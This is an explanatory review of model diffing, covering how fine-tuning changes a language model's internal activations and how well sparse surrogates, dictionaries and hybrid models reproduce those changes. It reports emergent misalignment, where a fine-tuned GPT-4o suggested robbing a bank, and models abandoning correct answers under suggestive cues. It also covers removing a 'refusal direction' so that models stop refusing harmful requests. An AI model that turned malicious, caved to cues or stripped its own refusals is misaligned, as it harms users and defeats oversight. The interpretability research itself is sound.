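# What fine-tuning changes inside language models, and how well learned surrogates reproduce it

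## Activations, fine-tuning and what a surrogate must reproduce

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous corpus, largely web pages, and then fine-tune it, training it further on far less data to turn it into an assistant, a reasoning model or a specialist in one field. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore the numbers it computes internally, often even on text that the original and fine-tuned models handle equally well. Researchers call the study of these internal changes *model diffing*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make a practical case for it in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, arguing that fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than pretraining, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. One way to test this is to build a surrogate, an add-on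 to the original model meant to reproduce what the fine-tuning did. If a small, readable add-on succeeds, it is a candidate explanation of the fine-tuning. However, there are several ways to measure success, and a surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned earlier, and the *target model* is the fine-tuned model. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, people, another AI system or an automatic check score responses the model generates, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Distillation trains one model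 on the output of another, usually a stronger one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was made by training the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, each layer using an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the tenth token can include information from the third. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the results,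 and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width. The intermediate values are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself. Each block reads its input from the stream and writes its result back.

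The value of the stream at one layer and one position is an *activation*, or hidden state. The *activation difference* is the target's activation minus the base's at the same layer and position when both models run on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses this definition. The text must be identical because models that write their own continuations soon produce different words, and subtracting at position 200 would then compare activations from unrelated text.

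### New computation and inherited shift

Because the stream is a sum, the activation difference splits exactly. Take one layer and one position. Write x for the vector that enters the layer, m for the vector after attention, and y for the vector that leaves, with B for base and T for target:

```
base:     m_B = x_B + Attn_base(x_B)
          y_B = m_B + MLP_base(m_B)

target:   m_T = x_T + Attn_target(x_T)
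          y_T = m_T + MLP_target(m_T)
```

(Attention also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. Normalisation, a rescaling of each block's input, sits inside Attn and MLP here.) Subtracting gives

```
y_T − y_B = (x_T − x_B)
          + [Attn_target(x_T) − Attn_base(x_B)]
          + [MLP_target(m_T) − MLP_base(m_B)]
```

The terms are the difference arriving from below, the change in attention output and the change in MLP output. The MLP term mixes two causes, since both the MLP's weights and its input have changed. Adding and subtracting MLP_base(m_T), the base MLP run on the target's input, separates them:

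```
MLP_target(m_T) − MLP_base(m_B)
    = [MLP_target(m_T) − MLP_base(m_T)]    new computation
    + [MLP_base(m_T) − MLP_base(m_B)]      inherited shift
```

*New computation* comes from the changed weights, with the input held fixed. *Inherited shift* comes from the old weights acting on an input that earlier blocks have changed. The attention term splits in the same way.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number, MLP_base(m) = 2 × max(0, m − 1), and fine-tuning raises the factor from 2 to 3.

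| | Base | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the layer | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention adds | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP receives | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| MLP adds | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Leaves the layer | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Given the target's input, the base MLP outputs 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. New computation is therefore 6 − 4 = 2, and inherited shift is 4 − 2 = 2. The final difference of 5 is the sum of 0.5 from earlier layers, 0.5 from attention, 2 from new computation and 2 from inherited shift.

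The split depends on the input we choose for comparing the two MLPs. Using the *base's* input would give 3 − 2 = 1 for new computation and 3 for inherited shift, with the same total. Using the target's input is the more useful convention for surrogates, because a working surrogate will run on something close to the target's stream.

How much a surrogate must supply depends on where it sits. If it adds the missing 2 units of new computation to this layer and the rest of the base model is unchanged, the output is 6 instead of 9, because the layer's input is still the base model's. A single vector added after the layer would have to supply all 5 units of the difference. But if earlier surrogates and the target's own attention have already brought the MLP's input to 3, the base MLP adds 4 by itself, and the 2 new units bring the output to 9. The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues, small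 sparse modules beside each MLP, rely on this. Each learns only the difference between the two MLPs on the same input.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, apply the same split to whole layers, attention and MLP together. They run the fine-tuned model, also feed each layer's input to the corresponding pretrained layer, and count the difference between the two outputs as the fine-tuning component. The initial vector plus the pretrained and fine-tuning components from every layer exactly equals the fine-tuned model's final state. Rescaling the fine-tuning component during a run also changes the model's behavior. Choosing the scale between 0.75 and 1.25 that most reduced a model's agreement with sets of statements about personality, politics and morals lowered that agreement by 2.8% to 25.2%, depending on the model.

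Their mathematics also shows why inherited shift matters. If a change of size 1 in a pretrained layer's input can change its output by at most B, then the final states of the two models differ by at most the largest accumulated fine-tuning component times (1 + B)^L, where L is the number of layers. For B = 0.1 and 28 layers, the factor is about 14. Real models may stay far below this upper bound, but it allows a small new computation in an early layer to become a large activation difference later. The size of the activation difference at a late layer is therefore a poor guide to how much that layer's weights changed.

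The equations need one adjustment for models such as the Pythia family, where attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). In these models the MLP receives x instead of m, so a change in attention reaches only the MLPs of later layers.

### Sparse dictionaries

An activation difference is still a list of thousands of numbers, and single numbers in it rarely mean anything. Single neurons are only somewhat better, since many of them respond to unrelated things. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out the usual diagnosis: networks represent concepts as approximately linear directions in activation space, and they pack in more concepts than the space has dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover those directions by rebuilding each activation a from a few learned ones:

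```
f = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)
â = W_dec · f + b_dec
```

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one *feature*. The matching row of W_enc determines when the feature fires and how strongly, and the matching column of W_dec is its *decoder direction*. A feature with activation 3 adds three times its decoder direction to the output. Training minimises the squared distance between a and â plus a penalty on the size of f, which pushes most entries of f to zero. *L0* is the average number of features active per token. Dictionaries are wide. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses 30,720 features for activations of 960 numbers. Its dictionary is a crosscoder, which has one shared code for two models.

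A *transcoder* uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates a step of computation rather than describing a state, as an SAE does. The language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained transcoders on up to billions of tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of a small model, without knowing which were which. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

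That is encouraging, but it does not show that features are natural units of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that closely match a single MLP neuron in both firing condition and decoder direction. In late layers, these features account for around half of all feature activations, sometimes more. The remaining features vary more between training runs. A list of features is therefore one description of a computation, and retraining the dictionary would probably change some of the entries.

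### What a surrogate can match

A surrogate can be meant to reproduce the target's hidden states, its next-token distributions, or its behaviour over a long response, and each of these has its own measure.

For hidden states the measure is *normalised squared error*, the squared distance between the surrogate's state ĥ and the target's state h, divided by the squared length of h:

```
error = ‖ĥ − h‖² / ‖h‖²
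```

A score of zero is perfect, and a surrogate that always produced the zero vector would score 1. A low score can make a surrogate look better than it is, so it means little without the base model's own score for comparison. For example, if the target's state has length 100 and the base's state differs from it by a vector of length 10, the base model scores 0.01 without any surrogate.

For next-token distributions there are two common measures. *KL divergence* compares the target's probability p(v) for each token v with the surrogate's q(v):

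```
KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )
```

It is zero when the distributions are equal, and it grows steeply when the surrogate gives little probability to a token that is likely under the target. *Top-1 disagreement* is a cruder measure, the share of positions at which the two models have different most probable tokens. Researchers compute both on fixed text, so each prediction starts from the same correct preceding text. Baselines matter here too, because much of any text is easy to predict. On text from the distilled reasoning model, Hu and colleagues found that even the base model's most probable token matched the target's at about 61% of positions.

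Behaviour is what a model does when it continues from its own output, for instance its accuracy on mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. *Gap recovered* puts this on a scale from the baseline to the target:

```
gap recovered = (surrogate − baseline) / (target − baseline)
```

If the base model has 40% accuracy, the target 80% and the surrogate 70%, the surrogate recovers 75% of the gap. A different baseline can change this figure considerably. A hybrid model, which is the target with its MLP weights reset to the base's, might reach 55% without any surrogate. Measured from that baseline, the same surrogate recovers 60% of the gap. When the target barely beats the baseline, the gap is so small that noise can produce almost any percentage.

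These measures can disagree, as an invented example shows. A model has just worked out an answer, and its next token is either "Wait" or "So". Its final state has two coordinates. The first is large but doesn't affect the choice. The score of "Wait" minus the score of "So" is twice the second. The target's state is (100, 1), which gives "Wait" a probability of 0.88. One surrogate produces (100, −1). Its normalised squared error is only 0.0004, but it gives "Wait" a probability of 0.12, so its top token is wrong and the KL divergence is 1.52. Another surrogate produces (50, 1). Its error is 0.25, hundreds of times larger, but its distribution matches the target's exactly.

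Shabalin and Piotrowski built something like the second surrogate. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The result had lower KL divergence than transcoders but substantially higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. Their experiment involved no fine-tuning, but researchers use the same two measures to judge surrogates for fine-tuning.

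A good next-token score does not guarantee matching behaviour either. A surrogate could copy the target's distribution at every position, except for shifting a thousandth of the probability to a token that the target would never produce and that starts an endless repetition. KL divergence would be 0.001 and top-1 disagreement would be zero. But over a response of 5,000 sampled tokens, the chance of never hitting that token is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so nearly every response of that length would end in a loop.

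The real numbers are milder but show the same pattern. The sparsest adapter of Hu and colleagues disagreed with the target's top choice on 13.6% of tokens, a large improvement on the base model. When it wrote its own answers to benchmark questions, 12.0% of them degenerated into repetitive text, against 0.2% for the target. The densest of their five adapters had 9.2% disagreement and 3.3% degenerate answers, so a modest improvement in next-token prediction came with a much larger one in long responses. Errors can also be harmless. A surrogate that wrote "Hmm" wherever the target writes "Wait" would be wrong at each of those tokens but might still solve the same problems and recover the whole gap.

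## What post-training preserves and alters in hidden representations

A surrogate has to supply only what fine-tuning changed, so it helps to know how much that is. The most direct way to find out is to locate a piece of knowledge or behaviour in both the base model and the target model, then compare the two. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for facts, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, comparing the base version of each with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (the SFT model) and the developer's final instruct version. The representations of facts and truthfulness looked much the same before and after post-training, while those of refusal often did not. The models' confidence also changed, but the neurons suspected of controlling it hardly did.

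### Facts and truthfulness

Du and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and answers TRUE or FALSE. The researchers save its activations, then run it on a false statement that differs only in the subject ("The city of Seattle is in France"), replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards TRUE, that layer and position carry information about the fact. They repeat this for every layer and position and average the results over many pairs of statements to map where the model carries this information.

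In Llama, the base model's map correlated with those of the SFT and instruct models at 0.979 or higher on all seven datasets, including one built from facts in the fine-tuning data. Mistral's correlations were similar, except for an SFT model that called most false statements true on one dataset, which left nothing to trace. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity between models, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so positions with a weak effect in both models agree exactly. Also, replacing the subject's activation in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word, which should work in any model that knows the fact. The maps show where a fact is, but not how the model encodes it. When the researchers moved activations between models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned model, but those from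 the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model, so post-training seems to have added encodings that the base model can't use.

For truthfulness they compared directions in activation space. The recipe is a subtraction of averages, with h the activation at the last token of a statement:

```
t = mean of h over true statements − mean of h over false statements
```

If the two groups of statements are otherwise similar, their shared features cancel and t points from "false" to "true". A new statement with a larger dot product h · t is judged more likely to be true. Adding t to the stream while the model runs should push its answer towards TRUE, and subtracting t should push it towards FALSE.

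The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. However, two quite different directions can both separate true from false statements, and a direction can separate them without the model using it. A transfer test is more informative, because it applies the base model's direction in the target model and compares the results with those from the target's own direction. If the base direction classifies the target's activations well, true and false statements still differ along it. If it also steers the target's answers, the later layers still respond to it.

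The base model's truthfulness direction worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own direction, both for classifying statements and for steering answers. Du and colleagues computed each direction on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for all six. In Llama's instruct model, the base direction classified 80.9% to 98.9% of statements correctly, compared with 82.5% to 98.8% for the model's own direction. They measured steering by the change in the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, as a fraction of the largest possible change. The base direction achieved 0.66 to 0.90 and the model's own direction 0.62 to 0.88, with a difference of at most 0.04 on any dataset. Mistral's instruct model showed the same pattern. This is the paper's strongest evidence that post-training preserved something, because it includes an intervention. But the tests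 covered only short statements with a TRUE or FALSE answer, so they would miss many ways an assistant can mislead.

### Refusal

The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in place of true and false statements. To induce refusal, the researchers add the direction r at one layer. To prevent it, they remove the part of every activation that lies along r, in every layer:

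```
h' = h − (h · r̂) r̂        (r̂ is r scaled to length 1)
```

The refusal score is the share of 100 responses that open with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

| Model | Harmful requests: no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests: no change | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
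| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers forward only to a limited extent. Results from the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma clearly support this, but those from Qwen and Llama's SFT model are more mixed. Removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as well as removing Qwen's own direction. Adding the base direction to Llama's SFT model produced refusals on 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model itself. Removing the SFT model's own direction still left 79% of refusals in place, so the removal test provides little evidence about that model.

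The base direction may also never have been a refusal direction. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its averages may mostly reflect the subject matter of the requests. The researchers also chose the most effective layer and token position for each model. For Llama, they used the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. The prompt templates differed too. The very low cosine similarity they report between Llama's base direction and the two later ones therefore reflects both a change in the model and a change in where they measured it.

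Refusal directions transfer better from instruct models to base models than the reverse. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) showed that an instruct model's refusal direction also works in the base model. One explanation is that the base model can already refuse, and fine-tuning mainly changes which inputs trigger a refusal.

### Confidence

Post-trained models often assign too much probability to their preferred token. One suspected cause is a small group of entropy neurons in the last MLP. These neurons write strongly to the residual stream, but in directions that favour no particular token. Their output lengthens the final vector, so the normalisation that follows scales the whole vector down, which moves the scores of all tokens closer together. This makes the model less certain without changing the ranking of tokens.

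Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons from the weights alone. They took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and kept the ten whose effect on token scores varied least across the vocabulary. In five comparisons of a base model with a post-trained one, eight to ten of the ten neurons were the same, and their weight statistics were nearly identical. The researchers conclude that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

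That goes further than the evidence. Because of inherited shift, a neuron with unchanged weights can still fire differently. If fine-tuning halved the activity of every entropy neuron this way, the model would become more confident, but comparing the neurons' weights would not reveal the change. Ruling this out would require comparing how strongly the neurons fire in both models, or switching them off in an experiment.

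### Reading both models through one dictionary

A frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers compare models without first choosing a concept, as they must to find a direction. They train the SAE on the base model's activations, freeze it, and use it to encode the activations of the base and post-trained models on the same text. Because the SAE is the same for both, any difference in the features comes from the models.

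The method assumes that the dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* and found that base-model SAEs can usually reconstruct a chat model's activations. Du and colleagues cite that work as a case of successful transfer, while Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, cites it as evidence that reconstruction becomes fragile after fine-tuning.

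Chopra's own experiment started with Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks and analyzed them using public SAEs for the starting model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the starting model and each copy on held-out examples, for raw activations and for the feature activations of the widest SAE (262,144 features).

| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
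|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (MultiNLI) | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra interprets this as substantial semantic drift that comparing raw activations misses. But part of the gap may come from how similarity is measured. Raw activations can share a large component that keeps their cosine similarity near 1 even when other components change. These SAEs also set a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small change can switch it on or off. Suppose the activation is (10, 1.1, 0.9) before fine-tuning and (10, 0.9, 1.1) after, and two features equal the last two coordinates when those exceed 1 and are zero otherwise. The raw cosine similarity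 is 0.9996, but the feature activations go from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), which have a similarity of zero. The study doesn't compare the feature drift with the drift from adding random changes of the same size to the starting model's activations. Without that control, its figures show that the features changed, but not that fine-tuning changed them more than random changes would.

Chopra also analyzed the activation differences without the SAE, subtracting their average over many tokens and finding the directions along which they varied most. The leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. A surrogate limited to one direction could therefore reproduce much of the token-by-token variation at layer 7 but little of it at layer 22.

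The study's claims about particular features are weaker. Chopra moved the starting model's activations along the most disruptive of these directions and recorded which features switched on or off most often. Safety training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. No other task showed this pattern, and Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the method keeps the top ten features for each direction it flags, so the counts reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Chopra also found that 40% of the features disrupted at layer 22 after MultiNLI training concerned computer code, although that training involves no code, but this percentage represents four features out of ten.

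Results from a frozen SAE are more convincing when researchers also test the features it finds. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a model's tendency to become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

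The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the pretrained GPT-4o and applied it to the chat version before and after harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts and took the top 1,000. They then added each feature's decoder direction to the original chat model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of responses coherent. The feature that produced the most misalignment fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting its direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

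The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment, as its activation had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that narrow bad data strengthens a malicious one because that character makes the bad examples more probable. The steering results support this, but one feature doesn't account for the whole change. The fine-tuned models showed different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any model's profile. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data also became slightly misaligned, mostly alongside incoherence, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them.

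A frozen dictionary cannot identify a feature it lacks, which matters for all of these results. Suppose it holds only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning adds a new one, (0.6, 0, 0.8). In an ideal reconstruction, the first feature rises by 0.6 and the remaining 0.8 goes into the error. A researcher reading the list of features would see a familiar one getting stronger, although 64% of the squared length of the change is missing from the list. Frozen dictionaries therefore tend to make fine-tuning look like the reuse of old features. Comparing the reconstruction error on the two models would detect some of the missing change but would not identify the new feature.

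Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and they expected the old dictionary to fit because their fine-tuning was brief. For longer post-training, they suggest tools such as crosscoders, which can include features specific to the chat model.

### Scaling and rotation in the weights

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked for regularities in the weights, which do not depend on the choice of text. They used the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix W as U Σ Vᵀ. Each column of V is an input direction, the matching column of U is its output direction, and the matching singular value on the diagonal of Σ is the gain between them. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they compared with its instruct version and with a model distilled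 from DeepSeek-R1.

Two regularities appeared. Post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor α (in the distilled model, the attention output matrix had a larger factor). It also rotated the input and output directions in nearly the same way, so a single rotation matrix Q describes both:

```
W_post ≈ (U Q) (α Σ) (V Q)ᵀ = α U (Q Σ Qᵀ) Vᵀ
```

To test the scaling, He and Cao replaced the post-trained models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. The instruct model's accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500 problems. The distilled model improved from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K, possibly because answers were limited to 1,024 tokens and the scaling also affects their length. Accuracy fell to zero when they used singular values from a differently pretrained model of the same architecture,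 or when they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices. Restoring the rotation on that side, using the rotation from the other side, brought GSM8K accuracy back to 84.5% for the instruct model and 61.5% for the distilled model. He and Cao conclude that the rotation encodes the core of what post-training teaches, and they report the same two regularities for reinforcement learning.

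This rotation changes activations less than the word "rotation" suggests. If all the singular values were equal, QΣQᵀ would equal Σ and the rotation would have no effect. The effect is also small when the rotation mixes directions with nearly equal singular values. For example, if a matrix has gains of 2.00 and 1.98 and Q exchanges the two pairs of directions, a rotation of 90 degrees, the gains become 1.98 and 2.00 and the output changes by about 1%. Exchanging the directions on the input side only, however, would send each input to the wrong output.

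When two singular values of a matrix are close, even a tiny change to the matrix is enough to mix their singular vectors, and it mixes the left and right ones almost equally. A shared rotation is therefore roughly what one would expect from any small weight update. This is consistent with the collapse that He and Cao observed, and it doesn't require the rotation to carry much meaning. The size of Q is a poor measure of how far activations move. To measure that, one has to apply W_post − W_base to the inputs the model actually receives.

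The scaling has a more definite effect. Multiplying both the query and key matrices by α multiplies the scores between tokens by α², which concentrates attention when α is above 1. Scaling up the matrices that write to the residual stream also lengthens the vector a block adds without changing its direction, and a cosine similarity like Chopra's would largely miss this.

### How much does fine-tuning reuse?

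The idea that fine-tuning mostly works with what pretraining has already built predates all these studies. Prakash and colleagues (2024) state it in the title of their paper on entity tracking, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on simple, precisely defined tasks and found that training often keeps the existing ability and adds a small change on top of it. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that preference optimisation against toxic text left the directions that promote toxicity in place and taught the model to bypass them.

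Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one mechanism through several stages of post-training. They studied cues, additions to a multiple-choice question that point to a wrong option without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B." Models often abandon a correct answer when a cue is added, which the paper calls caving. The researchers looked for attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) that cause caving by resetting a head's output on each question to its value without the cue and checking whether the correct answer came back.

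In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, pooled over four kinds of cue, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The base models already had such heads. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the post-trained model barely changed how often cues changed its answers, so those weights don't explain the difference between the two models.

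Much of the apparent increase in caving after post-training comes from the test format. Four of the six base models could hardly answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both base and post-trained models can handle, post-training significantly reduced caving in four of the six models. Fine-tuning the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues, raised its caving in chat format to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples.

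The final reinforcement-learning stage then increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues studied two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between each model's checkpoints from before and after this stage. The swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's response to a suggested answer.

This supports the view that post-training reuses heads from pretraining and changes when and how strongly they act. The truthfulness direction and the toxic persona feature fit the same pattern. But the heads played only a modest part in caving outside multiple-choice questions, and the paper claims only that post-training doesn't build this circuit, so it could still change other parts of the model. If the heads act differently only because their inputs from earlier layers have changed, a surrogate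 still has to supply the new computation in those layers.

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect in the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, and base models can't use some fine-tuned activations, which is evidence against a stronger form of the claim. The behaviours studied also make reuse more likely, because base models can already judge a simple statement, follow a hint and imitate a villain. A harder test is a behaviour that base models rarely show by themselves, such as checking and revising their own work over thousands of tokens.

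## Which layers, token positions and components carry the change

The attention heads that Gupta and colleagues traced may act differently after post-training because of a change in an earlier layer or at an earlier token. A surrogate cannot reproduce the effect of such a change if its add-on is in the wrong layer or works only at the wrong tokens. To locate such changes, researchers build hybrids of the base and target models and check which ones behave like the target.

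### Three ways to build a hybrid

*Model stitching* runs the first few layers of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) and passes the residual stream to the remaining layers of the other. If a hybrid that takes only its lower layers from the target behaves like the target, the changed weights in those layers are enough to produce the change. No translation between the models is needed because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so directions in the residual stream keep roughly the same meaning.

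*Activation patching* between checkpoints is more selective. The researcher runs a donor model on a prompt and saves its residual stream after layer k. The researcher then runs the recipient model on the same prompt, replaces its residual stream after layer k with the saved values at chosen token positions, and runs the remaining layers. The result is usually reported as the fraction of the difference between the two unpatched models that the patch transferred.

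*Block-output replacement* tests a single MLP or attention block. The researcher records the block's output in the base model, substitutes it for the same block's output in the fine-tuned model on the same text, and recomputes everything downstream. If the prediction changes, some of the effect of fine-tuning passes through that block.

The three methods can give different locations for the same change. For example, an invented three-layer model reads a statement followed by an answer cue. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now writes a 1 instead of a 0 at the statement's position. In layer 2, attention copies this number to the answer cue. In layer 3, the MLP multiplies it by 5 and adds the result to the score for "True".

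| Run | Score for "True" |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0 |
| Target model | 5 |
| Target's layer 1, base's layers 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Base with the target's statement state after layer 1 | 5 |
| Base with the target's statement state after layer 2 | 0 |
| Base with the target's answer-cue state after layer 1 | 0 |
| Base with the target's answer-cue state after layer 2 | 5 |
| Target with the base's MLP output in layer 3 | 0 |

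Stitching locates the change in layer 1, where the changed weights are. Patching locates the difference at the statement after layer 1 and at the answer cue after layer 2, so the token position it identifies depends on the depth of the patch. Replacing the MLP's output in layer 3 removes the whole effect, although that MLP's weights never changed; its output differs only because its input does, which is inherited shift. In general, replacing MLP_target(m_T) with MLP_base(m_B) removes both new computation and inherited shift. Inserting MLP_base(m_T) instead would remove only the new computation.

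The table also shows why a failed patch is weak evidence. After layer 2, the statement's state no longer matters, because its information has already reached the answer cue. More generally, hybrids combine parts that were never trained together, so they can behave in ways that neither original model does.

### Authorship: a judgment that became worse

The most detailed application of these methods is a preprint by a single author. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on one question: did a person or an AI write this German text? The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. The model's score for a text was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human". Laubrock measured how well these scores separate the two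 kinds of text with d′, a quantity from signal detection theory:

```
d′ = √2 · z(AUC)
```

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher in 76% of such pairs. A negative value means human texts tend to get the higher AI score. d′ depends only on the order of the scores, so a general bias towards "human" does not affect it.

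Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, separated the texts well. At two thirds of the network's depth, their median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance and often below it. However, the probe results are little evidence of hidden expertise, because the words of the text were enough to separate the classes and the activations still carried that information. A classifier using only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, and on the chats a probe on the average input embedding, before any layer had run, reached 1.48.

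Post-training made the answers worse on average. On the same plain prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Over three wordings of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. In most conditions the models gave nearly all texts the same answer, so these figures describe how strongly a model leaned towards that answer from text to text more than how often it was right.

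To locate the change, Laubrock used Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two 32-layer models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the hybrids combine the base model with the SFT model. The table gives d′ on the summaries.

| Model or hybrid | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
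| Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base lower layers, SFT layers above | +0.59 (first 8) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| SFT lower layers, base layers above | −0.50 (first 8) | −0.48 (first 6) |
| SFT with base states after the text, at layer 16 | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| Base with SFT states after the text, at layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

Combining the bottom six layers of the SFT version of OLMo 2 with the top 26 layers of the base model was enough to produce the whole decline. SFT therefore changed more than how the last layers put a finished judgment into words.

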